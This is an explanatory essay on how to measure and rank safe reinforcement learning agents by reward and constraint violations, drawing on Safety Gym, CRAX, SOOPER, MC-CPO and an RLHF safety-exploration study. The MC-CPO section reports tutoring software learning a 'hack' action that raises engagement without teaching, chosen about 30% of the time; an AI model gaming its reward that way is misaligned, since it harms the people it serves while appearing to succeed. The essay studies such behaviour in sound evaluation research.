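In the grid, regret can sensibly be measured against three policies: the best overall, the best within a budget of one fall per twenty episodes, and the best that never falls. The table gives the regret per episode against each.

| | Best of all (5.1) | Best within budget (4.55) | Best without falls (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0 |
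| Coin toss between routes | 0.55 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Short route | 0 | −0.55 | −1.1 |

Over 1,000 episodes, the robot on the long route therefore has a regret of 1,100, 550 or 0, depending on the baseline. Any agent that obeys a limit that reduces the achievable reward will have regret against the best unrestricted policy, however well it has learned. That regret combines the reward lost to the limit with the reward lost to the agent's own shortcomings. Under the budget of 0.05, the limit accounts for 0.55 of the robot's regret of 1.1 per episode, and its failure to use its allowance accounts for the rest.

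Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, measure regret against the best policy that satisfies the constraints. They point out that an unsafe policy can earn more than this reference, so its regret is negative and cancels shortfalls in other episodes. A robot that alternates between the short and the long route has regrets of −0.55 and 0.55, which add up to zero, although every second policy breaks the limit. Their *strong regret* adds only the positive terms, which gives 275 for this robot over 1,000 episodes. A robot that tosses a coin before each episode to choose its route falls equally often on average, but its strong regret is zero because the coin toss is part of a single policy that meets the limit.

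Müller and colleagues allow that, in practice, one might use the strong version for violations and the ordinary sum for reward. This seems reasonable as long as both appear together, because a reward regret of zero on its own could come from good learning or from falls.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also uses the best policy within the budget as its reference, and requires every policy during training to stay within the budget. It bounds *cumulative regret*, the shortfall summed over all episodes. Much of the earlier work bounded only *simple regret*, the shortfall of the final policy, so reward during training could be arbitrarily poor.

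Nobody knows the value of the best safe policy except in small problems. Wendl and colleagues report how much their agent improved on the cautious policy it started with. On a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, the trained agent earned roughly twice the reward of its starting policy while keeping to the cost limit throughout. The gain is substantial, but it doesn't show how much more a safe policy could have earned.

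### A task with a known safe return

In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) built a task so small that anyone can work out the best safe return. Their subject is tutoring software, which can learn to keep pupils engaged without teaching them anything. In the simplest version, each episode is a single action. "Hack" gives a reward of 1 for engagement but violates the constraint, while "prog" gives a reward of 0.6, teaches the pupil something and is safe. They trained each method for 20,000 episodes with ten seeds and reported results for the last 1,000 episodes.

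Unconstrained training reached a return of 0.999 and violated the constraint in 99.8% of episodes. The constrained method, MC-CPO, reached 0.600 with violations in 0.07% of episodes. Its return is 40% below that of the best unrestricted policy but matches that of the best safe policy, because 0.6 is the highest return possible with "hack" ruled out. The experiment thus confirms that the algorithm finds an answer known in advance, but it doesn't test safe exploration because the results leave out the first 95% of training.

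Olukola and Rahimi also trained a learner without constraints and blocked "hack" only at evaluation. Its return fell to 0.0005, because it had put nearly all its probability on the blocked action. During training it behaved just like the unconstrained learner. Pairing its training reward with its evaluation violations would therefore show a return of 0.999 with no violations, so both numbers have to come from the same episodes.

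Knowing the safe return also helps readers spot a suspiciously high reward. In a longer version with five steps, "hack" again gives a reward of 1 and every lesson gives 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that never hacks earns 2.941, which is what the filtered learner earned. MC-CPO earned 3.538. Olukola and Rahimi present this as an advantage over filtering, but MC-CPO still chose "hack" about 30% of the time. That share of hacking predicts a return of 3.54, so the whole surplus comes from the behaviour the method is supposed to curb. The higher return is therefore not evidence of better safe teaching, although the budget may permit some hacking and MC-CPO did have lower costs than the filtered learner on both of the learning measures reported.

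### Choosing a normaliser

Reward scales differ between tasks, so researchers divide each task's reward by a reference score before averaging. Ray and colleagues used unrestricted PPO as the reference in Safety Gym. According to a copy of the Safety Gym documentation at Ecosyste.ms, the reference runs lasted 10 million steps for the two simpler robots and 100 million for Doggo, the four-legged one.

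Tomilin and colleagues made the opposite choice for CRAX. Their *reward efficiency* is the mean of the reward curve over training, divided by $\hat{R}^{\star}$, the best final return among the methods compared.

They leave unrestricted PPO out of $\hat{R}^{\star}$ because it would push every safe method's score towards zero wherever staying safe means giving up a lot of reward. On the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity, PPO earned a reward of 5,376 with a cost of 1,153, far above the limit of 25, while PPOLag earned 2,443 with a cost of 12. A learner that matched PPOLag's final reward from the first step would score 1 with PPOLag as the reference but 0.45 with PPO as the reference, and most of the range above 0.45 might be reachable only by breaking the speed limit.

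P3O had the highest average efficiency of the four safe methods scored, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. It started fast but had more overshoot than the other methods on nearly every task.

One weakness of the CRAX normaliser, $\hat{R}^{\star}$, is that an unsafe method can set it. On the easiest level of Point Circle, P3O has the highest final reward of the four methods, but its final cost of 29 is over the budget. Another weakness is that adding a method with a higher final reward later would lower the other methods' scores.

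An unrestricted learner's reward isn't a reliable upper bound on what a safe learner can earn. At the middle level of Point Goal, unrestricted PPO earned 30.0, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 and stayed within the budget, so FOCOPS would score 2.4 with PPO as the reference. The best unrestricted policy must earn at least as much as the best safe one, so PPO was far from finding it. Rewards also depend on tuning. On Point Push, a tighter limit on the size of PPO's policy updates raised PPOLag's reward from 25 to 81, above the 64.5 that unrestricted PPO earned with the default setting.

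A ratio of rewards also changes when a constant is added to every episode's reward. On the grid, the long route earns 4, which is 78% of the unrestricted reward of 5.1. Adding 10 points to every episode raises that to 93% without changing how the policies rank. Reports should therefore give raw rewards alongside normalised ones.

### When a violation ends the episode

If a violation ends the episode, it also cuts off the reward that would have followed. Suppose two walking robots earn a reward of 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps. The first never falls and earns 1,000. The second walks just as well but falls at step 200 in half of its episodes, so it averages 600. The first robot's reward is 67% higher only because it falls less. In CRAX's Walker Pathway, the robot likewise collects a bonus for every step it stays upright, and a fall both ends the episode and adds to the cost.

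With negative step rewards, the effect reverses. At −1 per step, the robot that never falls gets −1,000 and the other gets −600, so falling gives a higher total reward. The grid has the same problem because every move has a reward of −1. A robot that has not yet found the goal gets −1 if it walks straight into the pit and −30 if it wanders for thirty moves.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, isolates this effect with two tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The reward is +1 per step in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes does badly on the +1 task and well on the −1 task, but its good score comes from the bias and is not evidence that it learned from the reward.

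Some methods deliberately take away future reward to discourage violations. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends the episode at the first violation, which gives an ordinary learning algorithm a reason to avoid one. *CaT* (2024), written for legged robots, is less strict. It gives each violation a probability $\delta$ of forfeiting all later reward, and $\delta$ grows with the severity of the violation. In practice, the program multiplies each reward by $1 - \delta$ and the robot keeps moving. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) adopts this rule partly because it needs little tuning even with many different constraints.

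*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explains that the multiplication also shrinks any penalties in the reward, so violating a constraint reduces them. A penalty of 4 for straining the motors stays at 4 on a safe step but falls to 2 when $\delta$ is 0.5 and to 0 when $\delta$ is 1. The paper proposes making every reward term non-negative, so that the agent receives a bonus for gentle movement instead of a penalty for rough movement.

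The original reward, before multiplication, should go in the table. The multiplied reward is unsuitable for measurement because it rises whenever violations fall, even if the robot does its task no better.

The reward on the last step also needs a note. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists the rewards its simulated robots receive on the step that ends an episode in failure. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, gets a penalty of 1, and the four-legged Go1 gets zero. Ant, also four-legged, still gets its bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus the usual penalties for effort and contact. Wendl and colleagues avoid an arbitrary value. When their agent trains in a learned model, an episode ends where the cautious policy would take over, and the final reward is a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to receive. If the takeover happened at the middle-left square of the grid, the exact figure would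 be 5, the value of the remaining five moves along the long route.

Readers can see the effect of early endings if a paper reports the average episode length and, for tasks such as walking, the reward per step. Both walking robots in the example earn 1 per step. Where a fall ends the job, the totals of 1,000 and 600 correctly reflect the lost reward, but they mostly restate the difference in falls. Averaging only the episodes without a fall is not a good alternative, because it would raise the short route's score on the grid from 5.1 to 6 by leaving out its failures.

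### When the reward contains a penalty

With a penalty $p$ for each violation, the agent trains on

$$R' = R - pN$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $N$ the number of violations, or more generally the total cost. If a paper reports $R'$, a better reward and fewer violations are not two independent findings.

CRAX includes PPOCost, a version of PPO that subtracts the cost from the reward during training. These are its results on the easiest level of Point Push, with the penalised reward worked out from the other two columns at $p = 1$.

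| | Task reward | Cost | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 64.5 | 227.7 | −163.2 |
| PPOCost | 26.9 | 150.8 | −123.9 |

PPO's task reward is more than twice PPOCost's. If the paper had printed only the last two columns, PPOCost would seem better on both reward and safety, although its only advantage is the lower cost. Tomilin and colleagues print both the task reward and the cost, so readers can see that PPOCost gives up task reward for a lower cost.

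When a paper reports only the penalised reward, a reader can sometimes recover the task reward by adding the penalty back, as in $-123.9 + 150.8 = 26.9$. This requires a fixed, known penalty and a violation count from the same episodes. The calculation fails for the Lagrangian method if the paper reports only totals, because the penalty coefficient changes during training. It also fails for a discounted return unless the penalty added back is discounted in the same way.

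Several penalties can apply to one event. The penalised learner in Olukola and Rahimi's experiments loses 0.5 for a lesson without progress and another 1.0 for engagement without progress. In the five-step task, a failed lesson triggers both penalties, so its reward drops from 0.6 to −0.9. A lesson on a new concept succeeds 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 on average after penalties. "Hack" is worth 1 before penalties and 0 after them, so it is worth more than the lesson before penalties and less after them.

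The reliable procedure is to record the task reward and each cost separately at every step, train on whatever combination the method needs, and report each component. Researchers should also check the environment's own reward for penalties. For example, HalfCheetah's reward in *SafeExplorer* includes a deduction of 1, which would remain in the "task reward" if researchers removed only the penalties they had added.

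## Why is neither number enough alone?

A robot can avoid every violation by doing nothing useful. On the nine-square grid, a robot that keeps pushing against the wall at the starting square never falls, but it earns −30 if its episode stops after thirty moves. The robot on the long route never falls either, and it earns 4. A count of violations gives both robots the same perfect score.

Reward alone has the opposite problem. It ranks the short route (5.1) above the long one (4) but doesn't show that the short route leads to a fall in every tenth episode. Readers can't infer danger from a high reward either, because recklessness doesn't always increase reward. When an accident ends the episode before the goal, an unrestricted agent may collect little reward because it has so many accidents.

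### Safe agents that never learned the task

Published experiments include agents of both kinds. Doan, Le and Ta (*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, 2025) trained several versions of DQN on three small grid worlds with lava between the start and the goal. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode. Plain DQN learned to reach the goal but often stepped into lava, and it earned less reward in layouts with more lava. A DQN restrained by "domain priors", a method from Karimpanal and colleagues, had few violations but earned zero reward.

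The restrained agent failed because of how the method defines an unsafe action. It builds a value function $Q_p$ from agents that have already learned related tasks, and treats an action as unsafe if its value is below the average for that state:

$$Q_p(s,a) < \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} Q_p(s,a')$$

Unless all the actions have the same value, at least one is below the average. The rule therefore labels an action "unsafe" even on empty floor. In these experiments the program checked 95% of the agent's proposed actions and replaced any it found unsafe. If it wrongly marks "forward" as unsafe on a harmless square, the agent can move forward on only one attempt in twenty. A map of the squares each agent visited shows the restrained agent staying near the start.

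To fix this, Doan and colleagues check the state before the action. They train a network to compress each image of the grid into a short list of numbers, so that states next to lava are far from safe ones. The program then checks actions only when the current state resembles one that has led to trouble. The new agent reached the goal, and it stepped into lava much less often than plain DQN. But it did so more often than the agent that stayed near the start, so the fix made the method worse if judged by violations alone.

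With three seeds and high variance in two of the three layouts, the experiment provides little evidence about small differences between the agents that reached the goal. A reward of zero is clear enough, but the restrained agent's low violation count is harder to interpret because its value function came from agents that had already trained on four tasks, including two of the three lava layouts in the test. Those agents presumably stepped into lava while learning, and a count that starts after that training leaves out those violations.

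Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, found a similar failure with four simulated robots. Episodes ended when the robot toppled or its head hit the ground, depending on the robot, and each method got a million steps and three runs. Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), which was pretrained on recorded demonstrations, started with a higher reward than the other methods but finished with a very low one on all four robots. It had fewer violations in total, but Zhang and Guo still count it as a failure because it never learned a good policy.

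Zhang and Guo's method, SSkP, uses demonstrations to predict how risky a short sequence of actions is, then chooses among the sequences with the lowest predicted risk. It earned more reward and had fewer violations than Recovery RL on all four robots, so ranking those two doesn't require weighing reward against safety. CPQ is harder to rank. Dividing reward by violations doesn't reliably reveal when a method has failed to learn a good policy. On the four-legged Ant, SMBPO had the highest ratio, even though Zhang and Guo say it also failed to learn a good policy there.

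### Why Q-learning has to try the dangerous actions

Learning and avoiding danger also conflict in theory, because Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires the agent to try every action infinitely often, including stepping into the pit. One might hope to meet this condition while making falls increasingly rare.

Suppose the robot explores with probability $\epsilon_k = 1/k$ on its $k$-th visit to the start, and never steps right there except when exploring. With four actions to choose from, the expected number of steps from the start into the pit over $n$ visits is

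$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{4k} \approx \frac{\ln n + 0.58}{4}$$

The total number of violations is about 1.9 after a thousand visits and 3.6 after a million. It grows without limit even though the violation rate falls towards zero.

If exploration fades faster, say as $1/k^2$, the expected total stays below 0.42 however long the robot trains. But the robot now has a $2/\pi$ chance, about 64%, of never stepping right at the start, so the condition for convergence fails. The robot loses nothing here, because stepping right leads into the pit. On another square, the same schedule could leave the best action untried, and the robot would have no evidence of what it had missed.

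The conflict disappears if the designer can identify the dangerous actions beforehand. If a shield removes "right" at the start, Q-learning only has to visit the remaining state-action pairs infinitely often, and it converges to the best policy that uses them. But if the shield wrongly removes a harmless shortcut, the agent will never discover the error.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

On the grid, a fall is cheap because the next episode starts afresh. If a fall destroys the only robot, the conflict is sharper.

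A second grid is identical to the first except that the bottom-middle square is ordinary floor, so going straight across earns 8. The robot can't tell the two grids apart until it enters that square, so its probability of ever entering it, $q$, is the same on both. It therefore falls with probability $q$ on the grid with the pit and misses the best route with probability at least $1-q$ on the grid without one. These two probabilities of failure add up to at least 1 for any learning algorithm. Outside information, such as a map, a sensor or a warning, can bring the sum below 1.

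Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) proved a far more general result about *asymptotically optimal* agents, whose performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible in every environment of a very broad class. Under a condition on the actual environment, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, because it has to keep testing options that might be better, and some of them are fatal. The theorem doesn't apply to agents with a weaker guarantee, such as eventually doing about as well as a human mentor.

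Moldovan and Abbeel instead rule out fatal options by requiring actions to be reversible. After a mistake, the agent loses only time and reward until it recovers, which makes trial and error practical. Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a good rule of thumb for some robots. But a reversible action can still do harm, since a robot arm can hit someone and then return to its exact earlier position.

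### What a guarantee has to assume

Methods that guarantee few or no violations rely on assumptions for their outside information. Wendl and colleagues assume the designer already has a cautious policy that satisfies the safety constraint, known limits on how sharply the environment's behaviour can change from one state to the next, and a learned model whose error bars contain the true values.

Before each action, their method, SOOPER, adds up the cost so far and a forecast of the cost to come if the agent takes the action and the cautious policy then takes over:

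$$\Phi = c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t)$$

If $\Phi$ reaches the budget $d$, the cautious policy acts instead. The forecast $Q_c$ is deliberately pessimistic because it adds a term proportional to the model's uncertainty, so unfamiliar states have a high predicted cost until the agent has data about them. Under the assumptions, the method meets the budget in every training episode with high probability. However, the guarantee concerns expected cost, and a budget above zero still permits some violations.

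On the grid with a budget of 0.05, this rule would block every step into the centre, because leaving it has an expected cost of 0.1. The robot would therefore earn 4, less than the 4.55 it could earn within the budget by tossing a coin between the routes. (The grid isn't a test of SOOPER's convergence theorem, which deals with continuous states.)

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make a similar guarantee for systems that learn from people's judgements, such as language models. The aim is to make the answers more helpful while keeping a measure of harmlessness above a threshold. Their method, ZO-LBPG, maximises

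$$V_r + \eta \sum_i \log\left(V_{g_i} - b_i\right)$$

where $V_r$ is the policy's expected helpfulness, $V_{g_i}$ its expected harmlessness on the $i$-th measure, and $b_i$ the threshold. The bracket is the safety margin. Its logarithm falls without limit as the margin shrinks to zero, which pushes the policy back from the boundary. The program also limits each update so that it uses up at most half of any margin. Since it can only estimate the margins from noisy yes-or-no judgements, it works with a cautious lower estimate of each.

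The guarantee covers every policy the method runs, including the slightly altered copies it uses to test which changes help. It requires a known starting policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin. It also assumes that, wherever the policy is close to one or more limits, some small change would increase its margin on all of them at once.

Even then the guarantee is probabilistic. Chen and colleagues bound the probability of failure by $T\delta$, where $T$ is the number of updates and $\delta$ is the error probability allowed at each. In their small synthetic experiment $T$ is 2,000 and $\delta$ is 0.05, so the bound is 100. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that experiment, and its safety record is only an observation. A small enough $\delta$ would make the bound meaningful but would also require more data or smaller steps.

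### Measuring the price of caution

That synthetic experiment is still useful because Chen and colleagues could calculate the best safe reward exactly. The problem has six states, three actions and three constraints. The best safe policy earns 5.31, and the starting policy, which picks actions at random, earns 3.87. They compared ZO-LBPG with a primal-dual method, which adjusts its penalties in response to violations, as the Lagrangian method does. They ran each method with ten seeds, once with many simulated judges per question and once with few.

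| | ZO-LBPG | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe policies during training, many judges | 0% | 66.6% |
| Final shortfall in reward, many judges | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Unsafe policies during training, few judges | 0% | 68.9% |
| Final shortfall in reward, few judges | 0.93 | 0.18 |

With many judges, ZO-LBPG achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over the starting policy, while the primal-dual method achieved 94%. With few judges, the figures were 35% and 87%. The primal-dual method did better on final reward but worse on violations, so a reader who saw only one of these measures would miss the tradeoff.

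Part of this shortfall comes from limited information. When Chen and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons that ZO-LBPG used to estimate each update, the shortfall fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and the method still had no unsafe policies. More comparisons make each estimate less uncertain, so the method can safely take larger steps.

The primal-dual method's violations were frequent but small. With many judges, the worst policy in its main sequence was only about 4% below a threshold of 3. The frequency also depended on tuning. Between 33% and 83% of policies were unsafe across the settings that Chen and colleagues tried, and they chose the setting whose average margin was closest to zero. The method can therefore reach a lower violation rate than 66.6%, although no setting they tried brought the rate near zero.

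They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with three seeds. ZO-LBPG raised its helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74 on a scale of 0 to 5, and none of its policies had an estimated harmlessness below the threshold of 2.25. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were below the threshold. A version trained for helpfulness alone improved quickly, but its harmlessness ended about 0.9 below the threshold.

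The primal-dual policies that were within the limit had an average helpfulness of 2.86, still above ZO-LBPG's final 2.74, so breaking the limit doesn't explain the whole difference. The primal-dual method could pass through unsafe policies to reach better safe ones, while ZO-LBPG had to stay within the limit throughout training. Staying safe during training therefore reduced helpfulness, but a comparison of finished policies wouldn't show the unsafe policies that the primal-dual method passed through.

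The experiment differs greatly from ordinary language-model training because it adjusted only eight parameters and used other models to simulate human judgements. The limit applies to average harmlessness, so a policy that meets it can still give some harmful answers.

Caution seems to have reduced reward less in Wendl and colleagues' experiments. They varied the penalty for uncertainty on a task where a cart must swing a pendulum upright without leaving a marked range. With a larger penalty, the agent met the constraint consistently, and they report no significant loss of reward. Smaller penalties brought higher reward. Their evidence is learning curves for a single task, which establish the direction of the trade-off better than its size.

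They also started SOOPER from three policies with different degrees of caution, on a harder task where a robot must reach a goal among hazards. All three runs met the constraint and converged to the same high level of reward. On this task, starting from a more cautious policy reduced the agent's reward early in training but not at the end. A larger surcharge might have a more lasting effect, since it keeps restricting the agent wherever the model remains uncertain.

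### Pricing harm into the reward

Some people would object that a correct reward already includes the harm, so the agent with the highest reward is the best agent and a separate count of violations is unnecessary.

This is right if we know how many points of reward to subtract for the harm. Suppose a fall on the grid causes damage worth 20 points. The short route is then worth $5.1 - 0.1 \times 20 = 3.1$, and the long route, at 4, is better. But for a reader who puts the damage at only 5 points, the short route is worth 4.6 and is better. If a paper reports the reward and the falls separately, readers can apply their own penalty, which they can't do if it reports only a total based on one penalty.

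Many safety requirements come as limits and imply no price at all. Ray and colleagues' reply to the objection is that a designer can't work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. This is a narrower claim than saying that no suitable penalty exists. On the grid, the difficulty lies in finding the threshold of 11. If the robot slips with probability $q$ when it leaves the centre, the two routes are equally good at a penalty of

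$$p = \frac{(6 - 9q) - 4}{q} = \frac{2}{q} - 9$$

That is 31 if the robot slips one time in twenty, 11 if it slips one time in ten, and 1 if it slips one time in five. To set the penalty, the designer would need to know how slippery the square is, which is one of the things the robot is there to learn.

Even knowing $q$ is not enough to convert a limit of one fall in twenty episodes into an equivalent penalty. When $q$ is 0.1, an optimal robot always takes the same route at any penalty other than 11, and at exactly 11 every mixture of the two routes is equally good. No penalty singles out the mixture in which the robot falls in 5% of episodes.

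Ray and colleagues also reject more sophisticated safety measures still based only on total reward, such as a minimum acceptable return or a limit on its variance. These measures treat a low reward from an accident the same as a low reward from a slow route. On the grid, a robot that takes the short route and falls on its third move earns −3, and so does one that wanders and reaches the goal on its thirteenth move.

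### When one violation is too many

The opposite objection is that reward becomes irrelevant when a single violation is intolerable. If a violation means somebody dies, no reward makes up for it, and a method that caused a violation in testing should be rejected.

Counting safety violations identifies which methods to reject, but it doesn't help choose among the rest. A robot that just pushes against a wall passes this test, as does one that is switched off. Cumulative reward is needed to judge whether a safe method is worth using.

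Wendl and colleagues compare methods in roughly this way, though they set a cost budget instead of banning violations. For five simulated tasks, they report each method's largest cost during training and its improvement over the starting policy. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five, and on each task it earned at least as much reward as every other method that stayed within the budget.

In another experiment, they halved the radius of the goal a robot had to find, then used two methods to improve a policy trained on the larger goal. SOOPER fell back on the original policy whenever it predicted too much cost, while SAILR braked the robot when it estimated that an action was too risky. Both met the safety constraint, but the robot learned more slowly with SAILR. A safe policy that still heads for the goal lets the robot keep making progress when it takes over, instead of stopping it as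 braking does.

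## How can the two numbers be turned into a ranking?

An agent that earns more reward than another and has fewer safety violations is better. Usually, though, the agent with more reward also has more violations, so researchers need a rule for weighing one against the other. They use several, and the same results can produce different rankings depending on which rule they choose.

### One set of results

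Safety Gym's first experiment, from 2019, is a good test case. Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 environments with hazards, using three seeds for each and a budget of 25. Two algorithms were unrestricted (PPO and TRPO), two added the self-adjusting penalty (PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian), and the fifth was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warned that the results don't show each algorithm's best performance.

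They divided each result by unrestricted PPO's result in the same environment, then averaged over environments and seeds. For the final policy's excess over the budget, the normalised figure is

$$\bar{M} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d}$$

where $J_c$ is the algorithm's final cost per episode, $J_c^{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's, and $d$ is the budget. (A tiny minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero if PPO itself meets the budget.) PPO therefore scores 1 on everything.

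| | Return | Cost rate | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |

CPO went over the budget in nearly every environment, while the simpler Lagrangian methods more or less kept to it. This contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that their environments were harder than those in earlier tests.

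Ray and colleagues did not publish the weighted sums, ratios and other rankings worked out below. These are new calculations from their averages.

### Dominance

One agent *dominates* another if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. This rule doesn't require deciding how much reward a violation is worth, so its rankings are hard to dispute, but it often leaves agents unranked. In the table, return and cost rate both increase in the order PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO, PPO, TRPO, so no algorithm dominates any other.

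This outcome is fragile. TRPO earned more than PPO and fails to dominate it only because its cost rate is 0.004 higher. The outcome also changes if safety is measured by the excess over budget instead of the cost rate. TRPO-Lagrangian then dominates PPO-Lagrangian, with a higher return and a smaller excess.

The choice of environments also affects the ranking. Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six for researchers who can't run all 18. On those six, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates PPO-Lagrangian, with a higher return (0.565 against 0.38) and a cost rate that is lower by only 0.001 (0.322 against 0.323). Four of the six environments use Point, the simplest robot, on which TRPO-Lagrangian did much better than PPO-Lagrangian, while the full set gives each of the three robots equal weight.

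### Constraint first, reward second

If the budget is a real limit, such as a legal one, an agent that exceeds it shouldn't rank above one that stays within it, however much reward it earns. Ray and colleagues therefore rank every agent that stays within the budget above every agent that exceeds it. Among agents that stay within it and trained for the same number of steps, they check whether one dominates another. A simpler version ranks the agents within the budget by reward alone.

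Read strictly, the rule can't rank the five algorithms on their Safety Gym averages, because all five have an excess above zero. Ray and colleagues also accept an average excess "within noise of zero", and they judged that the Lagrangian methods more or less enforced the constraint. These two methods then rank above the other three, but neither dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate. Under the simpler version, TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first.

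A normalised excess of 0.026 may also be larger than it looks. In an environment where PPO's cost is 225, PPO is 200 over the budget of 25. The policy would be over by 0.026 of that, or 5.2, so its cost would be 30.2, which is 21% over budget.

The rule's main weakness shows up with Doggo, the four-legged robot.

| Doggo environments | Return | Cost rate | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.218 | 0.021 |
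| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.277 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.552 | 0.878 | 1.065 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 0.688 | 1.029 | 1.513 |

PPO-Lagrangian approximately met the budget, but its average return was zero. The constraint-first rule still ranks it above PPO, TRPO and CPO, all of which learned to do at least part of the task. It shares first place with TRPO-Lagrangian, which doesn't dominate it because TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher cost rate.

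Ray and colleagues concluded that unrestricted learning could control Doggo but that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking, and they called for more research. A ranking can reflect that conclusion if it also requires a minimum return. If an algorithm had to reach at least a fifth of PPO's return, neither Lagrangian method would qualify on Doggo, so no algorithm would count as having solved the problem. The choice of minimum is another judgement, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

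### A weighted sum

A weighted sum always produces a ranking. Write $R$ for the normalised return and $\rho$ for the normalised cost rate, and score each algorithm by

$$R - w\rho$$

The weight $w$ is how much return one unit of cost rate is worth. With $w = 1$, giving up a tenth of PPO's return is worthwhile if it removes more than a tenth of PPO's cost rate.

TRPO and CPO have equal scores when $1.094 - 1.004w = 0.784 - 0.646w$, which gives $w \approx 0.87$. The other thresholds follow in the same way.

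| Weight $w$ | Winner |
|---|---|
| below 0.87 | TRPO |
| 0.87 to 1.19 | CPO |
| 1.19 to 4.55 | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| above 4.55 | PPO-Lagrangian |

Four of the five algorithms can win depending on the weight, so anyone who chooses it after seeing the results can largely choose the winner. Researchers should set the weight before the experiment, based on how serious a violation would be in the intended use.

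PPO can't rank first at any weight, even though no single algorithm dominates it, because a mixture of two others would do better. On these averages, using TRPO 99% of the time and CPO the other 1% would give about the same cost rate as PPO and a higher return, about 1.09.

A weighted sum also treats every unit of cost as equally bad, whether or not the agent is already over its budget. It can even rank a useless agent first. On Doggo, unrestricted PPO ranks first for weights below about 1.28, and PPO-Lagrangian ranks first above that, even though its return is zero.

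### Pareto sets and a range of weights

One way to avoid choosing a weight is to try many. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, tested eight safe learning algorithms on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power stations and managing stock. For each problem they first find the *Pareto-efficient* algorithms, meaning those for which no other algorithm has both a higher reward and a lower cost. They then rescale reward and cost to run from 0 to 1 and calculate

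$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde{R} - (1-\alpha)\tilde{C}$$

for 101 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ only the cost $\tilde{C}$ counts, and at $\alpha = 1$ only the reward $\tilde{R}$. The algorithm that wins at the most values is the "best-performing" one.

In one problem, an agent runs three compressors at a plant that separates air into gases. It has to meet customers' demand and service the machines before they fail. The budget is 25. These are the Pareto-efficient algorithms:

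| | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TRPOLag | −1,273 | 20 |
| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 |
| SACLag and SACPID | −274 | 11,461 |

The procedure ranks SACLag and SACPID as best, although their cost is more than 450 times the budget. TRPOLag is the only one of the eight algorithms within the budget, so it would rank first under a rule that puts the constraint before reward.

Rescaling explains much of this. The highest cost in the test, 11,676, becomes 1, so FOCOPS's cost of 616 becomes only 0.05, even though it is nearly 25 times the budget. If each measure is scaled from the lowest to the highest value among the eight algorithms, TRPOLag wins at 36 values of $\alpha$, FOCOPS at 25, and SACLag and SACPID at 40. At $\alpha = 0.5$, which appears to weight reward and safety equally, one unit of cost counts for only 0.12 units of reward. Ramanujam and colleagues themselves warn that normalising can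 shrink large differences in violations and so favour algorithms with high rewards.

The reward in this problem includes the cost of production and of buying product from outside, but unmet demand counts only as a safety cost. An agent can therefore raise its reward by supplying less. Ramanujam and colleagues report that SACLag persistently had the highest rates of maintenance failures and unmet demand, so its good reward probably came from leaving demand unmet.

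With the same procedure on the Safety Gym averages, and cost rate as the measure of safety, TRPO does best at 44 of the 101 values of $\alpha$, TRPO-Lagrangian at 29, PPO-Lagrangian at 20 and CPO at 8. An unrestricted algorithm would therefore rank first. Counting the values treats every weight as equally reasonable, including the many that give safety hardly any importance. A plot of the scores against $\alpha$, which Ramanujam and colleagues also provide, is more useful because readers can look up the range of weights they would accept.

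Listing the Pareto-efficient algorithms without picking a winner avoids having to weight reward against violations, but it may exclude few algorithms. All five Safety Gym algorithms belong on the list. An agent with no violations is on it, however little reward it earns, unless another agent with no violations earns more.

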